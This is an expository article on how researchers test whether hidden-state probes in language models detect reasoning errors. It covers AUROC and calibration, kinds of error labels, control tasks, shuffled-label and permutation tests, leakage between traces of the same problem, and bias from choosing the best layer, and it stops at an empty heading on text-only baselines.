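# Controls for probing studies and the detection of reasoning errors inside language models

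## Probes, their scores and three kinds of reasoning error

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal activations as the model reads or writes the text. Researchers in natural language processing began using probes around 2015, at first to find out whether word vectors carry grammatical information. They have since applied them to many other properties, including correctness. Language models now solve mathematics problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and several studies report that a probe can predict that a chain will go wrong while the model is still writing it.

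If that holds, an operator could use a probe, which takes little compute, to stop a bad attempt early or pass it to a person for review. Many readers also take such results as evidence that a model in some sense knows when it is making a mistake. But wrong answers tend to occur alongside other features, such as hard questions and long solutions, and a probe that picks up on those features can score well without detecting any mistake. Researchers use control experiments to tell whether a probe detects mistakes or only these features.

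### Hidden states and the classifier that reads them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write out their working at length before they answer. The working from one attempt at a problem is called a *trace*, and researchers usually divide it into steps at the blank lines. The choice of each token normally involves chance, so two attempts at the same problem can produce different traces and answers.

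Every token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for that token, called the *hidden state* at that token and layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in both studies below, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the fifth word of a trace depends only on the problem statement, those five words and the model's fixed weights. A probe therefore has no access to facts about the attempt that the text so far leaves undetermined, but the hidden state may hold the information in that text in a form that a simple classifier can use.

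The simplest such classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a toy hidden state of two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (0.5, 1.5) and b = 0.2, the sum is 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Since σ(−0.3) is about 0.43, the probe gives the property a probability of 43%. To train the probe, researchers collect many hidden states with known labels and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, without changing the language model.

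Most of the trouble in interpreting results comes from that separation between model and probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment that yields a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on the probe, the dataset and what a sensible baseline would have scored. Even a score well above every baseline would establish only a correlation between the hidden states and the property. Testing whether the model uses the information to produce its output requires an experiment that changes the hidden states.

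### AUROC and calibration

Most studies in this field report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong case a higher error score than a randomly chosen right case.

Suppose a probe has scored seven traces. Three are wrong, with error scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four are right, with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong trace with each right one gives 12 pairs. The wrong traces at 0.9 and 0.7 outrank all four right ones, which gives 8 correctly ordered pairs, and the wrong trace at 0.4 outranks two more. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, here 10 out of 12, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

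AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.83, and reversing the scale of a probe for correctness turns it into a probe for error with the same AUROC. AUROC also does not change merely because right answers outnumber wrong ones, whereas plain accuracy does. On data where 90% of answers are right, a rule that always guesses "right" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

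Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a probe's probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated probe gives a set of answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower is better for both, but a low ECE alone doesn't show that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a probe that always predicts the base rate also has a low ECE.

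### Three things that "reasoning error" can mean

A probe needs labels, and the phrase "the reasoning went wrong" covers at least three of them. Consider this problem: notebooks cost 4 euros each and a bag costs 3; someone buys six notebooks and a bag and pays with a 50-euro note; how much change is due? The right answer is 23. A model might write:

1. Six notebooks cost 6 × 4 = 26.
2. With the bag that makes 26 + 3 = 29.
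3. Wait, 6 × 4 is 24, so the total is 27.
4. The change is 50 − 27 = 23.

The *final label* records whether the final answer is correct, and here it is "right". The *step label* records whether a given step is valid, and for step 1 it is "wrong". The error in step 1 did not prevent the model from solving the problem, because the model later corrected it.

If the last step, after step 2, were instead "The change is 50 − 29 = 21, so the answer is 21", the final label would be "wrong", but the invalid step would still be step 1. If the model were then restarted many times from the end of each step, it might correct the error and reach 23 in four out of ten runs after step 1, three out of ten after step 2, and none after stating 21. The *unrecoverable step*, after which almost no continuation succeeds, would then be the last one, even though its subtraction is correct.

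In the first version of the trace, a probe that flagged step 1 would have found a real mistake, but anyone scoring it against final labels would count that as a false alarm.

Final labels are the easiest to obtain, because a program can extract the answer and compare it with a reference. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tests for numerical equality, then for symbolic equality, and counts an answer that the program cannot extract as wrong. Other researchers use a second language model to compare the answer with the reference. Grading errors occur with both methods, but the label usually records correctly whether the final answer is right.

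Step labels take more work. A parser can read bare arithmetic such as "6 × 4 = 26" and recompute it, but most steps in harder solutions can't be checked this way, so a human or a model has to judge them. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the earliest error in model-written solutions, and published 3,400 cases. A step counted as erroneous if it contained a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or a gap that affected the solution's validity. They asked only for the earliest error because later steps become hard to classify. For example, if a model finds x = 2 where x is 3, the algebra that follows may be sound but use the wrong number, as in step 2 of the notebook trace. Three annotators checked each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions,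 mostly because no three verdicts matched. Even among the remaining solutions to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8% of the flawed ones, so human labels are themselves rather uncertain on hard mathematics.

The same data show how often final labels and step labels disagree. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the annotators found an invalid step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The solutions came from open models available in 2024, and newer models may well have different rates.

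Researchers use *rollouts* to find out whether recovery is still possible. They cut the trace after some step, let the model continue from there several times, and count the continuations that reach the right answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses between 4 and 16 rollouts at each point tested, and treats recovery as lost once the success rate falls to 10% or below and stays there. Rollouts take a lot of compute because the model has to generate new reasoning for each one. The results also depend on the model as well as the text, since a stronger model might recover where a weaker one cannot. A rollout that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument still counts as a success. Many wrong traces also have no turning point, either because the model almost never solves the problem even from the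 start or because a correct answer stays within reach until the end.

### Correctness at intermediate answers

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that a model's internal states reflect whether its answers are correct. Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and try again, so one trace can contain several candidate answers. The study tests whether a probe can distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

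The team used six open reasoning models. Five belong to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on reasoning text from its larger model R1. The sixth was QwQ-32B. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, the American competition AIME, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles, with at most 1,000 problems per training set. The team split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new approach. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the reference. The team merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The label is thus a final label, applied several times per trace, and does not show whether the steps were valid.

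The probe's input for each chunk was the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token. The team searched over probes with one hidden layer of 16 or 32 units and probes with no hidden layer, which are equivalent to the logistic regression given above. The search selected the linear version in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, so the correctness information, whatever its nature, is easy to extract.

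Zhang and colleagues give the fullest figures for the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Right answers in training data | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| MATH | 77% | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| AIME | 35% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| KnowLogic | 44% | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Larger models tended to give better probes, and the probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME. The paper's summary slightly overstates the results by reporting every AUROC as above 0.7 and every ECE as below 0.1. The AUROC for the 8B Llama model on KnowLogic is 0.67, and three of the 24 ECEs are above 0.10.

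On AIME, the probe for the 8B Llama model had an accuracy of 0.85, a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.38. Together, these figures imply that only about 12% of the test answers were right. Calling every answer wrong would therefore have been about 88% accurate, and always forecasting a 12% chance of a right answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.10. The probe does no better than a constant on either measure. Its AUROC of 0.80 indicates some ability to rank answers, but is based on roughly 40 right answers to 30 problems. The MATH figure is much more reliable because it is based on 3,380 test answers to 491 problems.

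The team ran three further experiments. The first moved probes between datasets, again with the 8B Llama model. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, but on the logic puzzles the same two probes scored only 0.63 and 0.56. The second compared the distilled Llama model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without training in long reasoning. The Instruct model's hidden states gave a much weaker probe, and the team suggests that long-reasoning training strengthens the signal. The third tested whether probes could predict an answer's correctness before the answer appeared. The team gave every paragraph within a chunk the label of the upcoming answer and trained a probe at each stage. Accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer and was already within 14 points of the peak a tenth of the way through the chunk. Accuracy is again hard to interpret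 here, because 77% of the training answers were right and always guessing "right" might not do much worse than the peak.

The authors conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness" that the models fail to exploit, and they use the probe to stop reasoning early. Their data have one strength, which is that a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem. But the AUROC they report pools answers from all problems, and they do not compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the question or only the text, or with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

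### Correctness after four tokens

In November 2025, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reported that a probe can predict the final label with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of a trace.

The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. David took 1,500 problems from MATH, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, with 750 from levels 1 and 2 as an easy group and 750 from levels 4 and 5 as a hard group. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy group and 32.1% of the hard group. Each model wrote one trace of at most 512 tokens per problem, always choosing its most probable next token. At ten points between the 4th and the 512th token, David pooled the final-layer hidden states of the latest four tokens and reduced them to at most 128 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps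 the directions in which the states vary most. David then fitted a logistic regression at each point, holding out a fifth of the examples for testing.

At the fourth token the probe had an accuracy of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.84, and both stayed around 0.8 until past the hundredth token. David attributes their later decline to a change in the sample, since easy problems finish early and only 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running at token 512. His baseline, which combined the model's uncertainty about its next token with the length of the prefix, peaked at 0.59 at the eighth token. He interprets the results as suggesting that models track their own progress internally well before they put an assessment into words.

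By the fourth token, the model has written only a few words of preamble. No step exists yet that could be invalid, so it is hard to see how a probe could be detecting a mistake. The hidden state does contain the problem, which the model has just read, and problems differ a lot in how likely the model is to solve them.

The solve rates allow a rough estimate of the AUROC achievable from problem difficulty alone. Consider a predictor that receives only the problem's group, easy or hard, and gives every easy problem the same high score and every hard problem the same low one. In about 60% of all pairs of a right and a wrong trace, the right trace is from an easy problem and the wrong one is from a hard problem, so the predictor orders them correctly. In another 36%, both traces come from the same group, and each tie counts as half a pair. The resulting AUROC is about 0.77. A predictor with a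 finer measure of difficulty would score higher.

David evaluated the probe within each group, where the single bit carries no information, and it scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones at the fourth token, both well above chance. But each group still spans two levels and many topics, and with one trace per problem, the AUROC never compares a good attempt with a bad attempt at the same problem. Bulut makes this objection and supports it with public data from DeepSeek-R1. Scoring each of 192,315 solutions only by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, without using the trace, gives an AUROC of 0.873.

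The 512-token limit may also have distorted the labels. Reasoning models often need more than 512 tokens to solve a hard problem, and a trace cut off before its answer was probably graded as wrong. The reported solve rates imply roughly 620 wrong traces for Qwen3-8B, close to the 566 that reached the limit. If these are largely the same traces, then many were graded as wrong because they were unfinished, and the probe has learned to predict which problems need long solutions.

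Scores like these could reflect something other than knowledge of an error, such as difficulty or length. They could also reflect cues in the text of the trace, such as hesitation, backtracking or the form of the answer, which an attentive reader could notice without access to hidden states. The probe itself could also produce them, since a classifier with thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples can fit accidental patterns in its training data. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on labels unrelated to the states.

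## Shuffled labels and control tasks

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels for those examples. Suppose a researcher has 100 labelled traces and each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Each trace gives one equation, w · h + b = y, where y is positive for a wrong trace and negative for a right one. The 100 equations have 2,049 unknowns, the weights w and the bias b. Unless some hidden states are linear combinations of others, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels, including labels assigned by coin toss. Similarly, in two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points for all eight ways of labelling them right or wrong, unless the points lie on one line.

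A perfect score on the training data is therefore worthless as evidence, so researchers score probes on held-out examples. If the labels are random, weights that fit the training examples perfectly do not help on new ones, and the AUROC on the new examples will be about 0.5.

Testing a probe on held-out data does not rule out memorisation or luck. A test example may share a word, or a whole mathematics problem, with training examples, so a probe that memorised their labels can still score well. A small test set can also produce a high score by chance, especially if the researcher tries every layer and reports the best one. Training the probe on random labels can reveal these problems, but only if the researcher randomises the labels suitably.

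### A random label for every word

The best-known method comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can recognise the word "dog" in a hidden state, and remembers from training that "dog" is a noun, will score well even if the hidden state contains no grammar. To measure how far a probe could get in this way, they built a *control task*:

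1. List every distinct word in the collection of texts.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

"Dog" might now be an adverb throughout. Since the tag has nothing to do with grammar, the probe can predict it only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that did not occur in training, which puts a ceiling on its score. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

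selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers that read a sentence in both directions. On the first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's advantage of 0.1 points on the real task is therefore not evidence that ELMo stores grammar in a form that only a non-linear probe can find.

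Shrinking the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 helped, lowering its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% but on real tags only to 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help here. The MLP's accuracy on random tags rose slightly, to 93.4%. On a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, the large MLP did better on the random rule (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

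They also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network of the same kind, which received ELMo's word vectors but combined them with random weights:

| Hidden states | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

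The linear probe is less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, and hardly more accurate than on an untrained network with random weights. But its control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, falls from 75.7% on the untrained network to 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2. Word identity is harder to recover from layer 2, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% accuracy there probably relies more on something ELMo computed from the context. Hewitt and Liang present this as an alternative to the hypothesis that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, and the figures do not show which is right.

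### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to both the design and the purpose of the control task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the training tag for known words and the most common tag for the rest. This makes the control task unlike natural language, and so a doubtful comparison for real linguistic tasks. They also asked why researchers should prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since people learn a language partly by memorising its words.

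Behind this lies a disagreement about what a probe measures. Pimentel and colleagues define probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the property, R is the hidden state, and H is the uncertainty about T in bits, before and after one knows R. An imperfect probe extracts less than the hidden state contains, so every probe gives a lower bound, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, a deliberately weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

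The same reasoning leads Pimentel and colleagues to doubt probing itself. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so the states of a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce identical states, the states contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and reveal nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't propose a way to measure ease. Their argument seems correct for perfect probes with unlimited data. Hewitt and Liang, however, were concerned with ordinary probes, and for those it matters whether the probe or the language model worked out the grammar.

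In place of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues suggest a *control function* c, which removes some of the information from the hidden state. The *gain* is what the full state adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their control functions replaced each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. The uncertainty about an English word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 bits given a standard word vector and to 0.23 bits given the hidden state of BERT, a language model from Google. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because removing information never helps an ideal predictor. The Turkish estimate was negative because the probe on BERT's states fell further short of the ideal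 than the probe on word vectors. Estimates of gain therefore also depend on how well the probes have learned.

For a probe that predicts correctness, a researcher could choose a control function that keeps only the identity of the problem. The gain over this control would then measure what the hidden state adds about the particular attempt, which is more relevant to error detection than a comparison with random labels.

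### Untrained models, random projections and permuted inputs

The control task rests on the idea that only the probe can learn random labels, so control accuracy measures the probe's own capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this is only partly true. They compared three ways of reading parts of speech from the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Two were ordinary probes, a logistic regression and an MLP. The third used no separate classifier. Instead, they trained a sequence of 200 vectors that, when placed before the text, led GPT-2 itself to produce the tag. They repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

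| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Untrained GPT-2: real tags | Untrained GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression. By that criterion, it memorises the most. But on the untrained model it barely beats a rule that always guesses the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Control accuracy doesn't depend on the method alone, since it was lower on the untrained copy of GPT-2 than on the trained one by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. Training evidently makes words easier to tell apart in the hidden states, which helps any method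 that memorises words. Selectivity comparisons are therefore easiest to interpret when the probes use the same hidden states, or when the question is how accessible word identity is, as in Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers.

The untrained copy is another useful control, because it has the same architecture and receives the same text but has learned nothing. Any score above guessing on its hidden states comes from information in the text that survives mixing by random weights, together with what the probe has learned. The MLP's 47.9% shows that a lot of information can survive. That score is only slightly above the same probe's 45.7% on random tags, so memorised words could account for nearly all of it. A correctness probe could also score above guessing on an untrained model, because the hidden states would still contain many of the problem's words in scrambled form, and some problems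 are recognisably hard from their words.

A random projection separates the effect of vector length from the effect of the language model. The researcher describes the text with simple features, such as word counts, and multiplies them by a fixed random matrix to get vectors as long as the hidden states. A probe on these vectors has as many weights as a probe on the hidden states, but its input does not come from a language model. Random projections can also shorten the hidden states themselves. If a probe trained on 100 examples scores equally well after a projection from 2,048 dimensions to 50, the original score did not depend on having more weights than examples.

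Permuted inputs are most useful when a classifier receives something besides the hidden state. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the reader, on two models that reason in hidden vectors without writing their reasoning out. One of the reader's tasks was to pick which of four candidate answers the model would eventually give. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but a reader with the hidden states set to zero was right 35.9% of the time for one model and 39.1% for the other, so the candidates alone must have carried some information about the answer. With the hidden states intact, the reader reached 76.1% and 72.1%. The hidden states therefore contributed 40 and 33 points, and comparing these scores with 25% would overstate their contribution.

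Wang and colleagues report that the probe also performed at chance when hidden states were permuted across examples, apart from the advantage it got from the candidates. For a probe that takes only the hidden state as input, permuting the states has the same effect as shuffling the labels. The effect was different in this experiment because the candidates stayed with their correct answers.

### Permutation tests

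A permutation test uses random labels to find out whether a score could be luck. The researcher redistributes the real labels at random among the examples, trains and scores the probe again, and repeats this N times. If k of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

The real labels count as one of the N + 1 arrangements, so p is never zero. The lowest possible value is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same formula to compare one direction in the hidden states with 500 random directions, which makes the lowest possible value about 0.002.

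In Hewitt and Liang's control task, "dog" has the same random tag in training and testing, so memorising that tag raises the probe's test score. A plain permutation gives the occurrences of "dog" a random mixture of tags, so memorising them does not help at test time, and even a very large MLP would score about as well as guessing. A plain permutation test can therefore show that hidden states and labels are associated, but it does not measure how much of the probe's score on the real labels could come from memorisation.

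The shuffled-label test is valid only if every rearrangement of the labels would be equally likely if there were no association. This assumption is reasonable for unrelated examples but fails when the data include several traces of the same problem, because those traces tend to have the same label.

### Ten traces of the same problem

In a hypothetical experiment, a model produces 10 traces for each of 100 problems, always solving 50 of the problems and always failing the other 50. Traces of the same problem don't differ in quality, so there is nothing about an individual attempt to detect. But the hidden states do contain information about which problem the model is working on.

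If the researcher assigns 800 of the 1,000 traces to training at random, a typical test trace has about seven of the nine other traces of the same problem in the training set. The probe can learn that traces about problem 17 are wrong and recognise problem 17 in the test set, and its AUROC will be close to 1. This is *leakage*, meaning that information about the test labels has reached the probe through the training set.

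If the researcher shuffles the labels of individual traces, each problem gets a mix of right and wrong labels. Recognising problem 17 no longer helps, and the control scores about 0.5. The probe has only memorised a list of problems, but the gap between its score of nearly 1 and the control's 0.5 looks like excellent evidence that it detects reasoning errors.

Shuffling labels between whole problems gives a different result. For example, the researcher gives all ten traces of problem 58 the label of problem 17. The labels are now unrelated to the problems' content, but a probe can still learn problem 58's label from its training traces and apply it to its test traces. The control also scores close to 1, so selectivity is about zero and the leak is obvious. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with problems in place of words.

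To remove the leak, the researcher puts all ten traces of each problem on the same side of the split, for example with 80 problems in the training set and 20 in the test set.

| Split | Labels | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| By trace | Real | Close to 1 |
| By trace | Shuffled among single traces | About 0.5 |
| By trace | Shuffled among whole problems | Close to 1 |
| By problem | Shuffled among whole problems | About 0.5 on average |
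| By problem | Real | Above 0.5 only if something carries over to new problems |

A high score in the last row would still not come from mistakes in particular attempts, because no problem in this experiment has both good and bad attempts. The probe could score well because the hard problems resemble one another, and splitting by problem only stops it from memorising individual problems.

The words "on average" in the table matter because the test set has fewer independent examples than traces. With random labels and no ties, the standard deviation of AUROC for m right and n wrong examples is √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)). For 100 right and 100 wrong traces, that is 0.04. But if those traces come from 10 solved and 10 failed problems, and the probe gives all traces of a problem nearly the same score, the test in effect compares only 20 examples, and the standard deviation is 0.13. An AUROC of 0.70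 is then only 1.5 standard deviations above chance, but a researcher who shuffled the labels of single traces would calculate almost five. Shuffling the labels of whole problems gives the correct, wider range.

Leaks can also come from anything else that training and test examples share. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed for concepts such as intention in short stories about responsibility and blame. They wrote part of their data from templates covering eight types of scenario, and each story existed in Chinese and English. In each round of testing, they held out one whole type of scenario. They also trained separate probes for the two languages so that a story and its translation could not be split between the training and test data. Mathematics datasets can need similar care when they contain the same problem with different names or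 numbers.

David's high AUROC after four tokens can't come from leakage between traces, because his data had just one trace per problem.

### Shuffles that preserve structure

Besides problem identity, a probe can exploit position, since errors may be more common late in a trace and hidden states indicate roughly how far along the model is. Two recent studies of tasks other than error detection show how to design a shuffle that tests whether a probe relies on a particular kind of structure.

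In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) examined hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 25 tasks. They labeled each state by whether copying it into a second run, in which the model answers without reasoning, made the model answer correctly. This is neither a step label nor a final label. They kept all states from a question on the same side of each split, and their linear probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

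Earlier work had found that states from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones. A probe might therefore estimate a state's position and predict the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two controls. In the *origin control*, they gave all states at the same position one random label, so the 40th token, for instance, might count as a success for every question. A probe could solve this task only by identifying a state's position. In the *within-position control*, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but assigned the successes to random questions.

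| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that a linear probe can partly recover position. The within-position control shows that the actual success rates by position raise the score only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing, so position explains little of the real score. A plain shuffle would have put the baseline at 0.5 and could not have shown how much position contributed.

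Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task. The same probe had a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and an AUROC of 0.524, so it detected almost nothing. Averages over many tasks can hide weak results like this one.

Shuffling labels across questions also removes any tendency for some questions to succeed at more positions than others. A probe that detected only how easy a question was would therefore beat the within-position control, even with questions split properly. Shuffling labels among the states of a single question would test for this, because it preserves the question's overall success rate. Similarly, for traces, when a model solves a problem in some attempts but not others, shuffling labels among those attempts preserves the problem's difficulty.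 A probe that does no better than this control has learned nothing about individual attempts.

Jiang's study preserves the order of labels within each sequence. The models were small networks trained on artificial tasks in which the correct label changes from token to token. In one task, the label is the current depth of nested brackets, from 0 to 10. Jiang made control labels by moving each input's whole label sequence to another input, which preserves the typical depth at each position and the way depth rises and falls. Over ten permutations and three training runs per model, the control probes' mean accuracy stayed between 24.2% and 24.3%, while probes on the real labels reached 100%.

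Guessing uniformly among eleven possible depths would give an accuracy of about 9%. A predictor that used only position would reach the higher figure, since some depths are much more common than others at any given position. The difference hardly matters here because the real probes were perfect, but if a probe of step labels had an accuracy of, say, 30%, comparing it with 9% would be badly misleading. An equivalent shuffle for reasoning traces would move the entire sequence of valid and invalid labels from one trace to another, although differences in trace length would complicate this.

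### Choosing the best layer

Researchers who want to know where a model represents correctness usually train a probe at every layer, which means 32 probes for Llama-3.1-8B. The highest of the 32 scores is partly due to luck. If the labels are random, each AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the layers are independent, the highest score will average about 0.58. With the standard deviation of 0.13 from the 20-problem test set above, it will average about 0.77. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the true inflation is smaller, but it has to be measured to know by how much.

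A permutation test can measure the effect of picking the best layer if each shuffle repeats the entire search. The researcher shuffles the labels once, trains probes at all 32 layers on the shuffled labels, and records the highest score. Repeating this gives a range of best scores under random labels, which can be compared with the best score on the real labels. If the researcher picks layer 20 on the real labels and then shuffles the labels at layer 20 alone, the test compares the highest of 32 scores with scores from a single layer, so the p-value comes out too small. Each shuffle also has to repeat any other choice that depends on the scores, such as the token position, probe size or regularisation strength. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer on one set of problems and report its score on another.

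Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They probed six diffusion language models, which write a program by revising all parts of it over several rounds, to predict whether the program would pass its tests. They kept attempts at the same problem together when splitting the data and computed AUROC only between attempts at the same problem, so neither leakage nor differences in difficulty between problems can directly explain their scores. The AUROC for one model was 0.842, but this is the score of its best layer, which was chosen using the same scores, and it comes from 95 attempts at 19 problems.

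Miglani and colleagues' permutation test shuffled the labels but kept the fitted probe scores, so it did not repeat the training or the choice of layer. They acknowledge both limitations and do not claim statistical significance. They also recomputed the curves of AUROC by layer. In five of the six models, the peak moved to a different layer from the one originally chosen, though the peak scores changed little. Their data therefore support the claim that these models' hidden states correlate with correctness more strongly than any claim about which layer shows this best.

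In one case Jiang describes, the choice of layer is arbitrary even though the scores are not inflated. Probes on the bracket task reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so several layers tied for best, and the tied layers changed from one training run to the next. Jiang therefore names the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. Mehrafarin and Konstas had little room for selection bias of either kind, because they examined only three late layers, reported all of them, and found that the layer in their main results was within 0.003 of the best AUROC.

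### Associations that survive every shuffle

Even a well-designed permutation test rejects only the hypothesis that labels and hidden states are unrelated beyond whatever structure the shuffle preserves. Any real association will pass, including an uninteresting one. If wrong traces are longer than right ones and the hidden state reflects length, a probe that detects only length will beat its shuffled controls, and more data will only make the p-value smaller.

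David's probe at the fourth token would easily pass a shuffled-label test. With about 300 test problems and the solve rates he reports, random labels would give an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The real score of 0.84 is about ten standard deviations higher, which rules out luck, but problem difficulty could still explain it. To find out what information such a probe uses, researchers have to give the suspected information to a competing predictor, starting with the text itself, and see whether it does as well.

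## Text-only baselines

A language model computes its hidden states from the prefix, which is the problem and the trace so far. Subhnil and colleagues note that no probe of those states can therefore beat the best possible predictor that reads the prefix. Several researchers nevertheless report that probes find errors that the text does not reveal.

Such a claim can only be about how easily some kind of predictor can extract the information, not whether the information is present. A text-only baseline is the usual way to test ease of extraction.

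### Usable information

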